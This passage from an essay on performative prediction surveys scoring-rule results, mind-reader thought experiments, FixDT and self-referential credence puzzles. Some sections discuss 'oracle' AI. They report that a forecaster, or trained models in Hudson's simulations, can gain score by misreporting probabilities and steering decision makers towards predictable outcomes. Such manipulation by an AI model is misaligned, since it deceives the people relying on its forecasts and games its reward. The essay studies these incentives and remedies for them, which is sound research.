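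The same penalty gives worse results for the bank and the hospital. At the bank, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an average penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes the true chance 94.6%, so the average penalty is only 0.054. A forecaster that minimised its penalty would therefore announce a certain run, even though it could have truthfully announced a 10% chance. In the hospital, the forecaster minimises its penalty by announcing exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death, and the average penalty is 0.13. Any forecast above 70% would get the patient extra care and lower the risk to 20%, but the gap between forecast and risk would push the average penalty above 0.41.

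A different scoring rule would not remove the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has that probability as its only fixed point, yet another announcement scores better. This is true even if a change in the announcement always produces a smaller change in the true chance. They also show that such cases are typical, because if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that the best-scoring announcement will be a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

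In the charity example, if the forecaster lowers its announcement from 0.40 to 0.39, the true chance falls to 0.395. The mismatch adds only 0.000025 to the average penalty, while the fall in unpredictability subtracts 0.001025. Near a fixed point, the penalty added by the mismatch grows with the square of the lie's size, while the reduction from making the outcome more predictable grows in proportion to its size. A small enough lie in that direction therefore lowers the average penalty, unless the proportional reduction is zero at the fixed point.

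The size of the lie depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each unit of change in the announcement, which is 0.5 for the charity. Under a squared-error penalty with two outcomes, the bound of Oesterheld and colleagues on the mismatch becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

When the forecaster announces that the appeal will fail, the error can be at most 0.25, and it is 0.2. A forecaster with little influence can gain only from small lies.

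With two outcomes, someone who knows L can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but the rule is impractical because it must penalise the same misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. With several fixed points, their rule still leads the forecaster to favour the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions with a given L.

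They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under a squared-error rule, using 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. The search for the best forecast ran out of time in 52 cases. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 away from the fixed point. The errors therefore occurred in randomly generated examples as well as specially constructed ones, though these are toy models and a real forecaster might have far less influence.

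One remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking its influence into account. It then treats the chance produced by its last forecast as given and announces that chance as its next forecast. At the charity, a forecaster that starts by announcing 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that a prediction market comes close to one if each trader has little weight. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, although what happens to the bank's depositors still depends on its first forecast. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead adds audits to a model of forecasts with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

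These researchers are partly concerned with "oracle" AI, a proposal to make powerful AI systems safer by having them only answer questions about what will happen. Such a system could still affect the world through its answers. Hudson notes that it might learn to do this even if nobody trained it to, for example if it searched for the answer with the best expected score, or if developers kept the systems that scored best.

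### Forecasts for each possible act

If a forecast affects the world only because someone acts on it, that person can ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible action. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. The honest answers, 20% and 90%, can both be correct because neither depends on which action the hospital chooses.

The forecaster can still influence the choice. Hudson illustrates this with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision maker wants to choose whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative, and scores closer to 0 are better.

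- If it is honest, the decision maker chooses the first project. Its expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- If it claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the second. Its expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster does better by lying because the second project's failure is easier to predict. Nobody catches the lie because nobody tries the first project. In the hospital, the forecaster could truthfully say that the risk without extra care is 90% and falsely say that the risk with extra care is even higher. The patient would then not receive extra care, and the only forecast tested would be correct.

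Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decision maker always chooses the act with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats all acts and outcomes alike, can ensure that a single forecaster is honest about the best act and that the decision maker chooses it. Rewarding the forecaster more for better outcomes can avoid this result, but it requires specifying in advance how good each outcome is. The decision maker could instead choose at random, giving every act some chance so that any lie might be exposed. They would then sometimes have to take a terrible act, which few people could credibly promise to do.

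Hudson instead uses two or more competing forecasters. Each receives its own score for the chosen act minus the average score of the others. When they disagree about an act, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast. The rewards always add up to zero, and no forecaster benefits from making the outcome easier to predict, because doing so raises every score by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the increase.

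Suppose Ada and Ben both know the true chances of the two projects.

| What they announce | Project chosen | Ada's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | first | 0 |
| Ada gives the first project 20%, Ben is honest | first | −0.22 |
| Ada gives the second project 60%, Ben is honest | second | −0.25 |
| Both give the first project 20% | second | 0 |

Ada loses by understating the prospects of the first project because Ben's honest forecast still gets it chosen, and hers is then less accurate than his. She loses by overstating those of the second because the decision maker tries it. If they both understate the first project's prospects, they each get 0, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. The conspiracy is therefore unstable unless they can bind each other to it.

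Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the decision maker chooses the best act and the forecasts for that act are honest. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other acts, but they may lose nothing by it. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it has the zero-sum form, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

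The decision maker has to describe the acts in enough detail. If a diner asks only how much she would enjoy each restaurant, a forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her meal. She might then order something cheap and prove the forecast right. Asking about every dish would remove that influence but produce a long list. Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half leads to a better result, without giving the forecasters a reason to lie. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 acts.

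Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight acts, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured acts with better forecast outcomes. When training the forecasting models, Hudson accounted for how their forecasts changed the decision, so the models could learn to manipulate it.

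Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the acts the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight acts rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. These models had learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable acts. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all acts and the decision maker's results both kept improving, and the differences from training without competition were statistically significant.

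In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training two differing forecasts from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision. When the two forecasts were identical, the two methods did about equally well. This suggests that manipulation can be trained away, at least in a very small artificial world.

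The main weakness is that Hudson's proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If Ada knows more than Ben about one project, she can expect to beat him whenever the decision maker chooses that project, so she again has a reason to promote it. Hudson leaves open the case of unequal information.

Dividing the work between two forecasters would avoid this difficulty. One recommends an act and is paid according to how well it turns out. The other predicts the result of that act and is paid for accuracy. The second forecaster cannot change a decision that has already been made, so it has no reason to lie, even if the two know different things. But the decision maker then has to put a value on the outcome to pay the first forecaster, and the zero-sum method was designed to avoid that.

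## A mind reader that sets the odds by what you believe

A newspaper's forecast can affect a vote only after people have read it. A mind reader can respond to a belief that an agent has told nobody about. Reaber's mind reader looks up an agent's credence in a proposition A at a time t and sets the chance of A at a later time u by a response function f, which she knows. Suppose A is the proposition that a certain lamp will light, and the mind reader uses

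f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x.

If her credence is 0.8, the lamp has a 62% chance of lighting, so she is too confident. If her credence is 0.2, the chance is 38%, so she is not confident enough. Her credence matches the chance only at 0.5.

The mind reader responds to what the agent really thinks. If that belief is wrong, she has no separate, correct belief, whereas a forecaster who publishes the wrong number may still privately know the right one.

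### Why her credence has to be a fixed point

Reaber's formal proof that a rational credence must be a fixed point makes these assumptions:

- The agent's credences obey the axioms of probability.
- She is certain that the mind reader will set the chance by f, and she knows what f is.
- She knows at t that it is t.
- She introspects perfectly, so at t she is certain what her own credences are.
- She follows Lewis's Principal Principle. If she conditions on facts about the world's history up to u, and they entail that the chance of A at u is some number, that number is her credence in A.

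Let P be her credence function at t, and let c be her credence in A. The vertical bar means "given that".

1. c = P(A | P(A) = c). She is already certain that her credence in A is c, so conditioning on it changes nothing.
2. This equals P(A | the chance of A at u is f(c), and P(A) = c). She is certain that a credence of c leads to a chance of f(c), so adding that chance changes nothing either.
3. This equals f(c), by the Principal Principle.

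Therefore c = f(c). The principle applies in the last step because her credence at t and the chance at u both belong to the world's history up to u. The step would fail if she were conditioning on something like a look into a crystal ball, which can override the chances. Reaber thinks the same condition holds if an utterly reliable predictor foresaw her credence and set the chance in advance, even if A is about the past and her credence cannot influence it.

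The proof holds even if her evidence does not point towards the fixed point beforehand. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes an agent who learns that the chance of A will differ by 0.5 from whatever credence she adopts, unless she adopts 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. By Reaber's proof, 0.79 is the only credence she can rationally hold. Carr denies that this is a reason to think the evidence supports A to degree 0.79. The two claims are compatible, because she would know that any other credence was wrong, but nothing she learned made A look 79% likely until she adopted 0.79.

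### What a mind reader can enforce

Suppose the mind reader wants the agent to be 90% confident that the lamp will light. It can commit to the constant function f(x) = 0.9 and tell her so. The only fixed point is 0.9, so that is the only credence she can rationally have. The mind reader does not need to read her mind to do this, because it gives the lamp a 90% chance of lighting whatever she believes. It could enforce any other credence in the same way.

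The belief it enforces is therefore correct. The lamp will stay dark one time in ten, but a credence of 0.9 allows for that. If the mind reader chooses f(x) = 1 instead, she is certain that the lamp will light, and it does.

A mind reader might also try to enforce a belief with a threat or a reward. That gives the agent a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) gives a similar example of someone whose evidence suggests that her partner is cheating on her. It might be practical for her to believe that he is faithful, if she could, but the evidence would still be against it.

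To make the agent confidently wrong, the mind reader has to break one of the proof's assumptions. The easiest to break is that she knows f. Suppose she is 95% sure that the mind reader is using f(x) = 1 and 5% sure that it is using f(x) = 0. Her credence that the lamp will light should be 0.95, but if the mind reader is using f(x) = 0, the lamp stays dark. This is ordinary deception about which function the mind reader is using.

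A mind reader can also exploit an agent's poor introspection. Suppose Laila can tell how confident a classmate is that she will go out with him, and says yes with probability 1 − c if his credence is c. He thinks of himself as a pessimist and is certain that his credence in a yes is 0.1, when it is actually 0.9. He therefore calculates that she has a 90% chance of saying yes, which matches his actual credence. But Laila responds to his actual credence, so the chance is 10%.

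The student knows exactly how Laila responds, and his only mistake is about his own mind. He also meets Reaber's weaker condition for agents with imperfect introspection, that their credence in A should equal the value they expect f to have. His misjudgment may not be irrational. Carr argues that an agent can have misleading evidence about her own credences, since the reliability of introspection is an empirical matter. A predictor could look for people who misjudge themselves, or try to persuade confident people that they are timid.

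The agent may also fail to notice when the reading takes place. Suppose the lamp has a 90% chance of lighting if her credence that it will light is at least 0.8, and a 10% chance otherwise. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are fixed points. If she expects to settle on one of them but has no idea which, her credence before the reading should be 0.5. A mind reader that reads her before she realises would find her at 0.5 and set the chance to 0.1.

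### When every credence is right

In Reaber's example King's Advisor, the king of Mars has captured someone and made him an "advisor" on whether to execute prisoners. Each morning the king sends him one prisoner's history. After the advisor has studied it, the king learns the advisor's credence that the prisoner will die, either from the court mind reader or by asking him. The king then arranges for the prisoner to die with a chance equal to that credence. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point.

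The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a similar case called Leap, which Konek and Levinstein discuss. Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of making it equals his credence that he will. William James wrote about such cases in 1896: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself". James added that the doubter would also be right, because he would perish.

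The fixed-point condition doesn't help Bob or the adviser decide what to believe. Conditionalization, the usual rule for revising beliefs, seems to do better. By this rule, an agent who learns something should adopt the credences she previously had conditional on it. If Bob would have given himself a 70% chance of success in a situation like this, he should be 70% confident when he finds himself in one.

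Reaber finds this answer uninformative, because it only moves the question to the agent's earlier credences. It can also go wrong if the agent doubts that she will react rationally. Suppose she may learn tomorrow that a mind reader is setting the chance of the lamp lighting by f(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, whose only fixed point is 0.5. She is 99% sure that this news would make her credence drop irrationally to 0 and stay there until the reading, which would make the chance 0.9. Her credence today that the lamp will light if she gets the news is therefore about 0.9. If she then gets the news, stays calm and conditionalizes, she adopts that credence, and the chance falls to about 0.18. Conditionalizing therefore gives her a credence other than 0.5, the only one she could rationally hold.

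There might be a special rule for choosing among fixed points, such as taking the one nearest to 1/2 or the one furthest from it, but Reaber notes that either rule would fail when two fixed points tie. And if an agent has always ended up at the fixed point nearest to 1/2, she should expect from experience to do so again, whatever the rule requires. But if experience could justify any habit, an agent who had always ended up away from a fixed point could be rational to do so again, which seems wrong. Reaber suspects that there is no informative rule, but admits that these arguments are weak.

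An agent who cares about accuracy has a reason to prefer some fixed points over others. Under the squared-error penalty, her expected error at a fixed point x is x(1 − x), which is largest at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1. Bob would therefore do best to be certain, but accuracy gives him no reason to be certain of success rather than failure.

Carr denies that he must be certain at all. In her version of the case, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. Carr gives three reasons why a credence of 0.5 can be rational:

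- The student may have good evidence, from self-observation or even from neuroscientists, that she is the kind of person who will be uncertain in such a situation.
- What the teacher told her is perfectly symmetrical between success and failure, and 0.5 is a symmetrical response.
- It would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

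The last of these is the hardest to answer. A student who chooses to be certain instead of having a credence of 0.5 may end up more accurate, but she has learned nothing that makes success or failure more likely.

### May an agent choose what to believe?

Bob wants to survive, and the adviser may have views about who deserves to die. If the evidence leaves every credence open, perhaps they may choose the one they want. The philosopher David Velleman defends something close to this, on Reaber's reading. His critics, including Cian Dorr, Rae Langton, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul, object that a rational belief must be a response to evidence. Velleman thinks this requirement is a prejudice that comes from generalising too quickly. In most cases an agent's belief has no effect on whether it is true, so she needs evidence to get it right, but in a case like Leap, whatever credence Bob has will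 match the chance.

Reaber leans towards Velleman for two reasons, neither decisive. An agent who is away from a fixed point just before the reading will be irrational unless she moves to one, so rationality should at least allow her to move. It is also hard to see what a ban on such moves would achieve, since it would not make her beliefs truer, more accurate or more reliable.

The adviser's position adds to the case against a ban. The prisoner's history affects his fate only through the adviser's credence, so an adviser who waits for evidence about what will happen will never get any. He can't avoid influencing the outcome by adopting a credence of 0.5 either, because then half the prisoners die. If he can choose his credence, it is hard to see why he should give the prisoners' interests no weight.

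Reaber thinks the adviser would probably fail at first to bring his credences into line with his wishes. After many days, though, he might come to think of himself as simply deciding each prisoner's fate as he reads the file. Reaber compares him to someone who comes to believe that she will be watching channel seven by deciding to press "7" on the remote. Nobody thinks she is irrational. She has an intention and acts on it, whereas the adviser's belief affects the outcome directly. Velleman would ask why that difference should matter to whether the belief is rational.

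When an agent decides to go left, she usually comes to believe at the same moment that she will go left. That belief is hard to treat as a response to evidence, because the main evidence for it is her decision, which does not come first. Some philosophers go further and hold that an intention is a kind of belief. If they are right, people choose what to believe about themselves whenever they decide what to do. A predictor trying to make someone wrong about her next act then has to contend with a belief that she forms by deciding how to act.

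### Settling on the best fixed point

*FixDT*, an essay by the researcher Abram Demski, develops this idea into a decision theory. The name, which comes from Scott Garrabrant, is short for "fixed-point decision theory". An agent in this theory does not start with a set of probabilities. It starts with a response function, which takes each set of probabilities it might adopt and gives the probabilities that would then be right. It chooses what to believe under two constraints:

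- **Epistemic constraint:** the probabilities must be a fixed point of the function.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the fixed points, the agent should choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Demski requires the function to be continuous so that there is always a fixed point to choose. An agent who thinks that its beliefs make no difference has a constant function, with only one fixed point, so it has nothing to choose. Bob can choose any credence, and if all he wants is to reach the other side, he should be certain that he will. On this theory, he ought to choose his belief for its consequences.

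Demski also tries to explain action in this way. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to it turning on. The robot can then start the motor just by becoming certain that it will start. Similarly, a general's troops go where he expects them to go. If a robot's wheels followed its expectations like this, a robot that was sure it would go left would go left, unless the wiring failed. A predictor that could choose the robot's belief could therefore choose which road it took, and the belief would be true.

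The theory runs into trouble when the agent has to discover the response function for itself. It sees only what happens, not the chances, and only after adopting one particular set of probabilities. Suppose Bob practises on a row of shallow ditches, where his chance of clearing each one equals his credence x. He gives equal weight to this true account and to a rumour that his chance is only half his credence. His combined estimate of his chance is

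0.5x + 0.5(x/2) = 0.75x,

and the only fixed point of this function is 0. He expects to fail, and he fails. He learns nothing from it, because the truth and the rumour both imply that someone with a credence of 0 will fail. Giving the rumour less weight would not help, since any weight at all removes every fixed point except 0.

In *FixDT*, Demski describes the same difficulty with a false hypothesis that pulls every probability halfway towards one fixed point. If the hypothesis has enough weight, it eliminates the other fixed point, and the agent never sees its predictions fail. Someone who wanted Bob to fail could keep him at the bottom of the ditch just by starting the rumour. Bob would predict every jump correctly despite being wrong about how his confidence works.

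Demski thinks an agent can learn some fixed points but not others. A fixed point is attractive if nearby beliefs produce chances even nearer to it, and repulsive if they produce chances further away. Suppose certainty that the motor will turn on is an attractive fixed point, and the motor turns on 97% of the time when the robot is 90% confident that it will. The robot's experience then favours hypotheses that assign a higher probability to the motor turning on, and the robot moves towards certainty. Near a repulsive fixed point, experience favours hypotheses that lead away from it. If the motor copies the robot's probability exactly, every belief is a fixed point and none is attractive, which leaves the robot in Bob's position.

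An attractive fixed point may be far worse than a repulsive one. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts influence how many banks suffer runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising. The executives could tell them to lower every forecast by 10%, but the forecasts would then no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

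A robot's designers could try something similar by building a motor that shifts the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them, which would make the good fixed points attractive. But the motor would need a built-in criterion for success, and if the designers took this far enough, the motor would be making the decisions. FixDT therefore gives a clear answer for an agent that already knows its response function, like Bob at the chasm, but not yet for one that has to learn it.

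### A bribe paid in accuracy

So far, the agent has been choosing among credences that would all be correct. In Greaves's case Imps, which Konek and Levinstein call the most vexing of her examples, an agent can be more accurate overall by believing something false. Emily walks through a garden and plainly sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5y chance of coming out to play. Emily knows this, so her credence that each of them will come out is also 1 − 0.5y.

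Her error about the child in front of her is (1 − y)². For each of the others, a credence that matches the chance has an expected squared error of the chance times its complement. Her expected total is therefore

(1 − y)² + 10 × (1 − y/2)(y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

| Credence in the child she sees | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Error about the child she sees | Expected error about the ten | Total |
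|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily believes what she sees, her total inaccuracy is 2.5, the worst she can do. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she is completely wrong about one thing and completely right about ten, for a total of 1. With four children in the summerhouse instead of ten, the two totals would be equal, and with fewer than four she would do better to believe what she sees.

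This is a problem for epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to beliefs and treats accuracy as the goal of belief. Its supporters use it to explain why credences should obey the axioms of probability and why agents should update by conditionalization. If the theory also recommends denying that there is a child in plain view, something seems to have gone wrong.

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument conflates the act of adopting a belief with the state of having it. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An act is good if it changes the world in the way the agent wants,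 while a belief, like the detective's record, is good if it fits the world as it is.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Given her evidence, she should recognise that there is a child in front of her and that all ten others will come out. A state that gave all eleven facts a credence of 1 would contain no error, so she should prefer it to her own. According to Konek and Levinstein, this makes her irrational. If she moved to that state, the chance of each of the other children coming out would drop to 0.5, and her expected error would rise to 5. That is a reason not to move, but it does not show that her present beliefs fit the world. If she had believed her eyes from the start, her credences would have matched the chances, and she would have had no reason to prefer any others.

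Taking the bribe can still be the best act for someone who wants nothing but accuracy. Konek and Levinstein point out that building the Large Hadron Collider might also give that person more accurate beliefs, yet nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build one. They compare taking the bribe to a man buying his partner socks for her birthday and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her wishes perfectly, but only because he had changed them.

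Their account gives plausible answers elsewhere. In Leap, any credence is rational, because Bob's credence always matches the chance. In a case like Laila's, where the chance is 1 − x, only 0.5 is rational. So on their account, Bob wouldn't be epistemically irrational if he chose the best fixed point, as FixDT recommends.

But they need an extra principle to deal with Imps. If Emily really is certain that there is no child and that the other ten will come out, then by her own credences she has made no errors. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the chances she knows about, even when her credences differ from those chances. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because someone could construct a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

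Carr raises a deeper difficulty with the method that Konek and Levinstein favour, in which Emily compares her beliefs with a set of beliefs that would be perfectly accurate only as long as she did not hold it. Carr thinks that this comparison makes sense between mathematical objects, since a list of numbers can be close to the truth whether or not it describes anyone's beliefs, but that it makes less sense as a way for Emily to pursue accuracy. The yoga student has the same problem. She knows she would be perfectly accurate if she became certain of doing the handstand. Yet if she starts with a probability of 0.5 and ignores the effect of her belief, she calculates an expected squared error of 0.5 for being certain.

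Carr concludes that if epistemic utility theorists count the effects of adopting a belief, they can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but they lose conditionalization and other attractive rules. If they ignore those effects, they keep the rules but can no longer justify them as ways of getting closer to the truth. She prefers to keep the rules and look for another justification, so she too thinks that Emily should believe what she sees.

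In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen presses a similar objection against Konek and Levinstein with the example of a car trader. A new car and a used one have the same market value, but the new one will lose value as soon as the trader buys it. A car's value depends on its price, not on how it came to have that price, but a sensible trader still considers how buying the car will affect its value. By the same reasoning, if rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy, a rational agent should consider how adopting a belief will affect that belief's accuracy.

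Marxen rejects the assumption that rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy, rather than concluding that Emily should take the bribe. Marxen argues for this with a more ordinary example than Imps. A student called Sony has to take a mathematics course, which will go well only if he does some unpleasant preparation. If he becomes very pessimistic about the course, he won't do the work. His history suggests a 50% chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so it seems rational for him to be 50% confident that he will do badly. That credence has an expected squared error of 0.25. If he were certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the work and be right, with an expected error near zero. His credence of 0.5 would therefore be irrational under any theory that requires agents to adopt the most accurate belief.

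Reaber's framework suggests that Sony's credence of 0.5 makes sense only while he doesn't know whether he will become too pessimistic to do the work. If he knew that he would still be only 50% confident when the time came, he could infer that he would not be too pessimistic, and he should then expect to do well. The objection still stands on this reading, because certainty of failure would still look more accurate to Sony today, and it would be absurd to advise him to adopt it for that reason.

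The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the theory that Marxen attacks. On his view, Emily should take the bribe, and people think otherwise because they rely on the rule of thumb of checking whether a belief fits the evidence. This rule is much easier to use than a calculation of expected accuracy, and it gives the same answer in nearly every case, failing only in bizarre ones where a belief affects its own accuracy. Marxen answers that such situations are common, as Sony's case shows. If Pettigrew is right, a mind reader with enough children in the summerhouse can make it rational for Emily to disbelieve what she sees, provided she can bring herself to.

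## A mind reader that makes every belief wrong

Laila's classmate could avoid being wrong by being exactly 50% confident, because the chance of a yes changed smoothly with his credence. If the response function has a jump in the right place, there may be no credence that matches the chance it produces. *The Unexpected Clanging*, a puzzle posted on an internet forum, describes such a case.

Two boxes stand in front of an agent. One holds a little monkey with a cymbal, and the other is empty. The monkey will clang its cymbal in exactly one hour. While she waits, the agent estimates the probability that the monkey is in the first box, and she forms her last estimate, p, three seconds before the clang. Omega, an AI that can perfectly simulate her deliberation, worked out p before she entered the room. It then put the monkey in the first box with probability q:

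- If p is above 0, q = p/2.
- If p is 0, or she has no estimate, q = 1.

If her estimate is 0.6, the chance is 0.3, and if her estimate is 0.3, the chance is 0.15. Only 0 equals half of itself, but if her estimate is 0, the monkey is certain to be in the first box, so no estimate matches the chance it produces. If she knows the rule, she knows before she hears anything that her final estimate will be wrong.

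The exception at 0 removes the fixed point. If Omega used q = p/2 for every estimate, she could be certain that the monkey was in the second box, and she would be right.

The agent can only wait. The puzzle is meant to show that a predictor can cause this kind of trouble by responding to what an agent expects, even if the agent never acts on that expectation.

### How wrong she has to be

Omega can guarantee that she is wrong, but she can make her error as small as she likes. The squared gap between her credence and the chance is (p − p/2)² = p²/4. Her average penalty under the squared-error rule is this squared gap plus q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the monkey's location is. The sum is p/2. If her credence is 0.01, the monkey is in the second box 99.5% of the time, and her average penalty is 0.005. Halving any positive credence halves the average penalty, but the penalty at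 0 is 1, so there is no best credence.

In the discussion under the puzzle, one commenter asks why it matters if she is slightly wrong, since she could get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward for accuracy. This is a good point if she only wants the reward.

It would not work against a harsher rule. Suppose a lamp lights if x, her credence that it will light, is below 1/2, and stays dark otherwise. When the lamp lights, her squared error is (1 − x)², which is more than 1/4. When it stays dark, her squared error is x², which is at least 1/4.

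| Credence | Squared gap under Omega's rule | Lamp under the harsher rule | Squared error under the harsher rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | lights | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | lights | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.06 | lights | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | stays dark | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | stays dark | 1 |

If she is 95% sure that the lamp will light, it stays dark. Her best option is a credence of 1/2, which is no more accurate than if she knew nothing about the lamp.

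### Liar sentences about belief

The harsher rule doesn't need a lamp. *FixDT* mentions a self-referential statement that works in the same way. Call it L:

L: My credence in L is below 1/2.

L is a version of the liar sentence that concerns degrees of belief. Suppose the agent always knows her own credences. If her credence in L is below 1/2, she knows that L is true and should be certain of it. If her credence is 1/2 or more, she knows that L is false and should give it a credence of 0.

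Philosophers first studied versions about outright belief. The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan gave the example "You do not believe this sentence." If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Roy Sorensen calls someone in this position an "anti-expert", a person whose opinions on a topic are reliably wrong. An onlooker who knows what you believe can work out whether the sentence is true, but you can't use your own unreliability in the same way.

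In the 1980s, Sorensen, Tyler Burge and Earl Conee discussed agents who have good reason to accept a statement of the form "p is true if and only if I do not believe p". The title of Conee's 1987 paper, *Evident, but Rationally Unacceptable*, sums up one reaction to the problem. For example, a reliable brain scan might show an agent that she doesn't believe Buridan's sentence. She then has excellent evidence that it is true, but believing it would make it false.

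Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that nobody can rationally believe that she is an anti-expert. If they are right, perhaps the agent should refuse to believe that Omega is using its rule. But Omega could let her watch it play the same trick on a thousand other people. She would then have to ignore strong evidence to avoid believing that she is an anti-expert, which seems no more rational.

Many philosophers deal with the original liar sentence by denying that it is true or false. Someone could say the same about L, but the monkey is still in one of the boxes, regardless of how we treat self-referential sentences.

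In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argues that Newcomb's problem has a similar hidden self-reference and no right answer. He compares its predictor to Descartes' demon, which thwarts people's beliefs. The comparison doesn't hold for an agent's beliefs about her own act, since Newcomb's predictor does nothing to make them false.

### Vague, imprecise and suspended belief

Reaber considers a mind reader that sets the chance of some proposition at 0.9 if the agent's credence in it is 1/2 or less, and at 0.1 if her credence is higher. The agent might object that her credence is too vague for there to be a fact about which side of 1/2 it is on. Caie takes a similar approach to outright belief in *Belief and Indeterminacy* (2012). He argues that when a proposition is indeterminate, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes it.

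Reaber replies that the mind reader has to do something in borderline cases too, and can decide in advance what that will be. Suppose it has a light, visible to the agent, that is on whenever her credence is high and off whenever it is low. In between, the light may be either on or off. If it is on at the moment of the reading, the chance will be low, and if it is off, the chance will be high. An agent with a middling credence can look at the light and see that the chance isn't middling. This version needs no sharp line between credences, but the agent must know exactly when the reading happens. Reaber isn't sure that such a device could easily exist.

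Some philosophers think that a rational credence can be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.7. Perhaps the chance then only has to fall within the range, in which case the range from 0 to 1 would always pass. Reaber objects that the usual reason for having an imprecise credence is not knowing the chance, but this agent knows exactly what chance results from her state of mind.

The agent might instead suspend judgment, which Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues is the rational response to a "Probabilistic Liar." Omega's rule makes this difficult, because the monkey is certain to be in the first box if the agent has no estimate. If she knows the rule and knows that she has suspended judgment, she can infer that the monkey is there. But once she does, her estimate becomes 1 and the chance falls to 1/2. She can keep suspending judgment only by refusing to believe something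 that follows from what she knows.

### Relaxing the standard

If no credence meets the standard, maybe the standard is too strict. Moral philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. By the same reasoning, an agent might not be irrational for failing to match her credence to a chance when she can't. Reaber replies that a more lenient theory would have to permit something strange, by letting her have a credence that differs from a chance she knows, violate the axioms of probability, or ignore evidence that her credence affects the chance. Calling one of these responses "rational" would not make her predicament any less odd.

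Caie accepts the second of these in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), where he argues that an agent may sometimes have to violate the axioms. In the case of L, violating them can make her credences more accurate. The axioms require her credences in L and in its negation, not-L, to add up to 1. If both are 1/2, L is false and each squared error is 1/4, for a total of 1/2. No other pair that adds up to 1 has a lower total. If she keeps her credence of 1/2 in L but becomes certain of not-L, L is still false, and her total error falls to 1/4.

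She is then certain that L is false and also 50% confident that it is true. The argument for this combination relies on the effects of adopting a credence, as does the argument that Emily should disbelieve in the child she can see. Anyone who thinks Emily should believe the child is there has reason to reject both arguments.

A milder proposal is that she should get as close to the chance as she can. People have repeatedly suggested this to Reaber, who has three objections.

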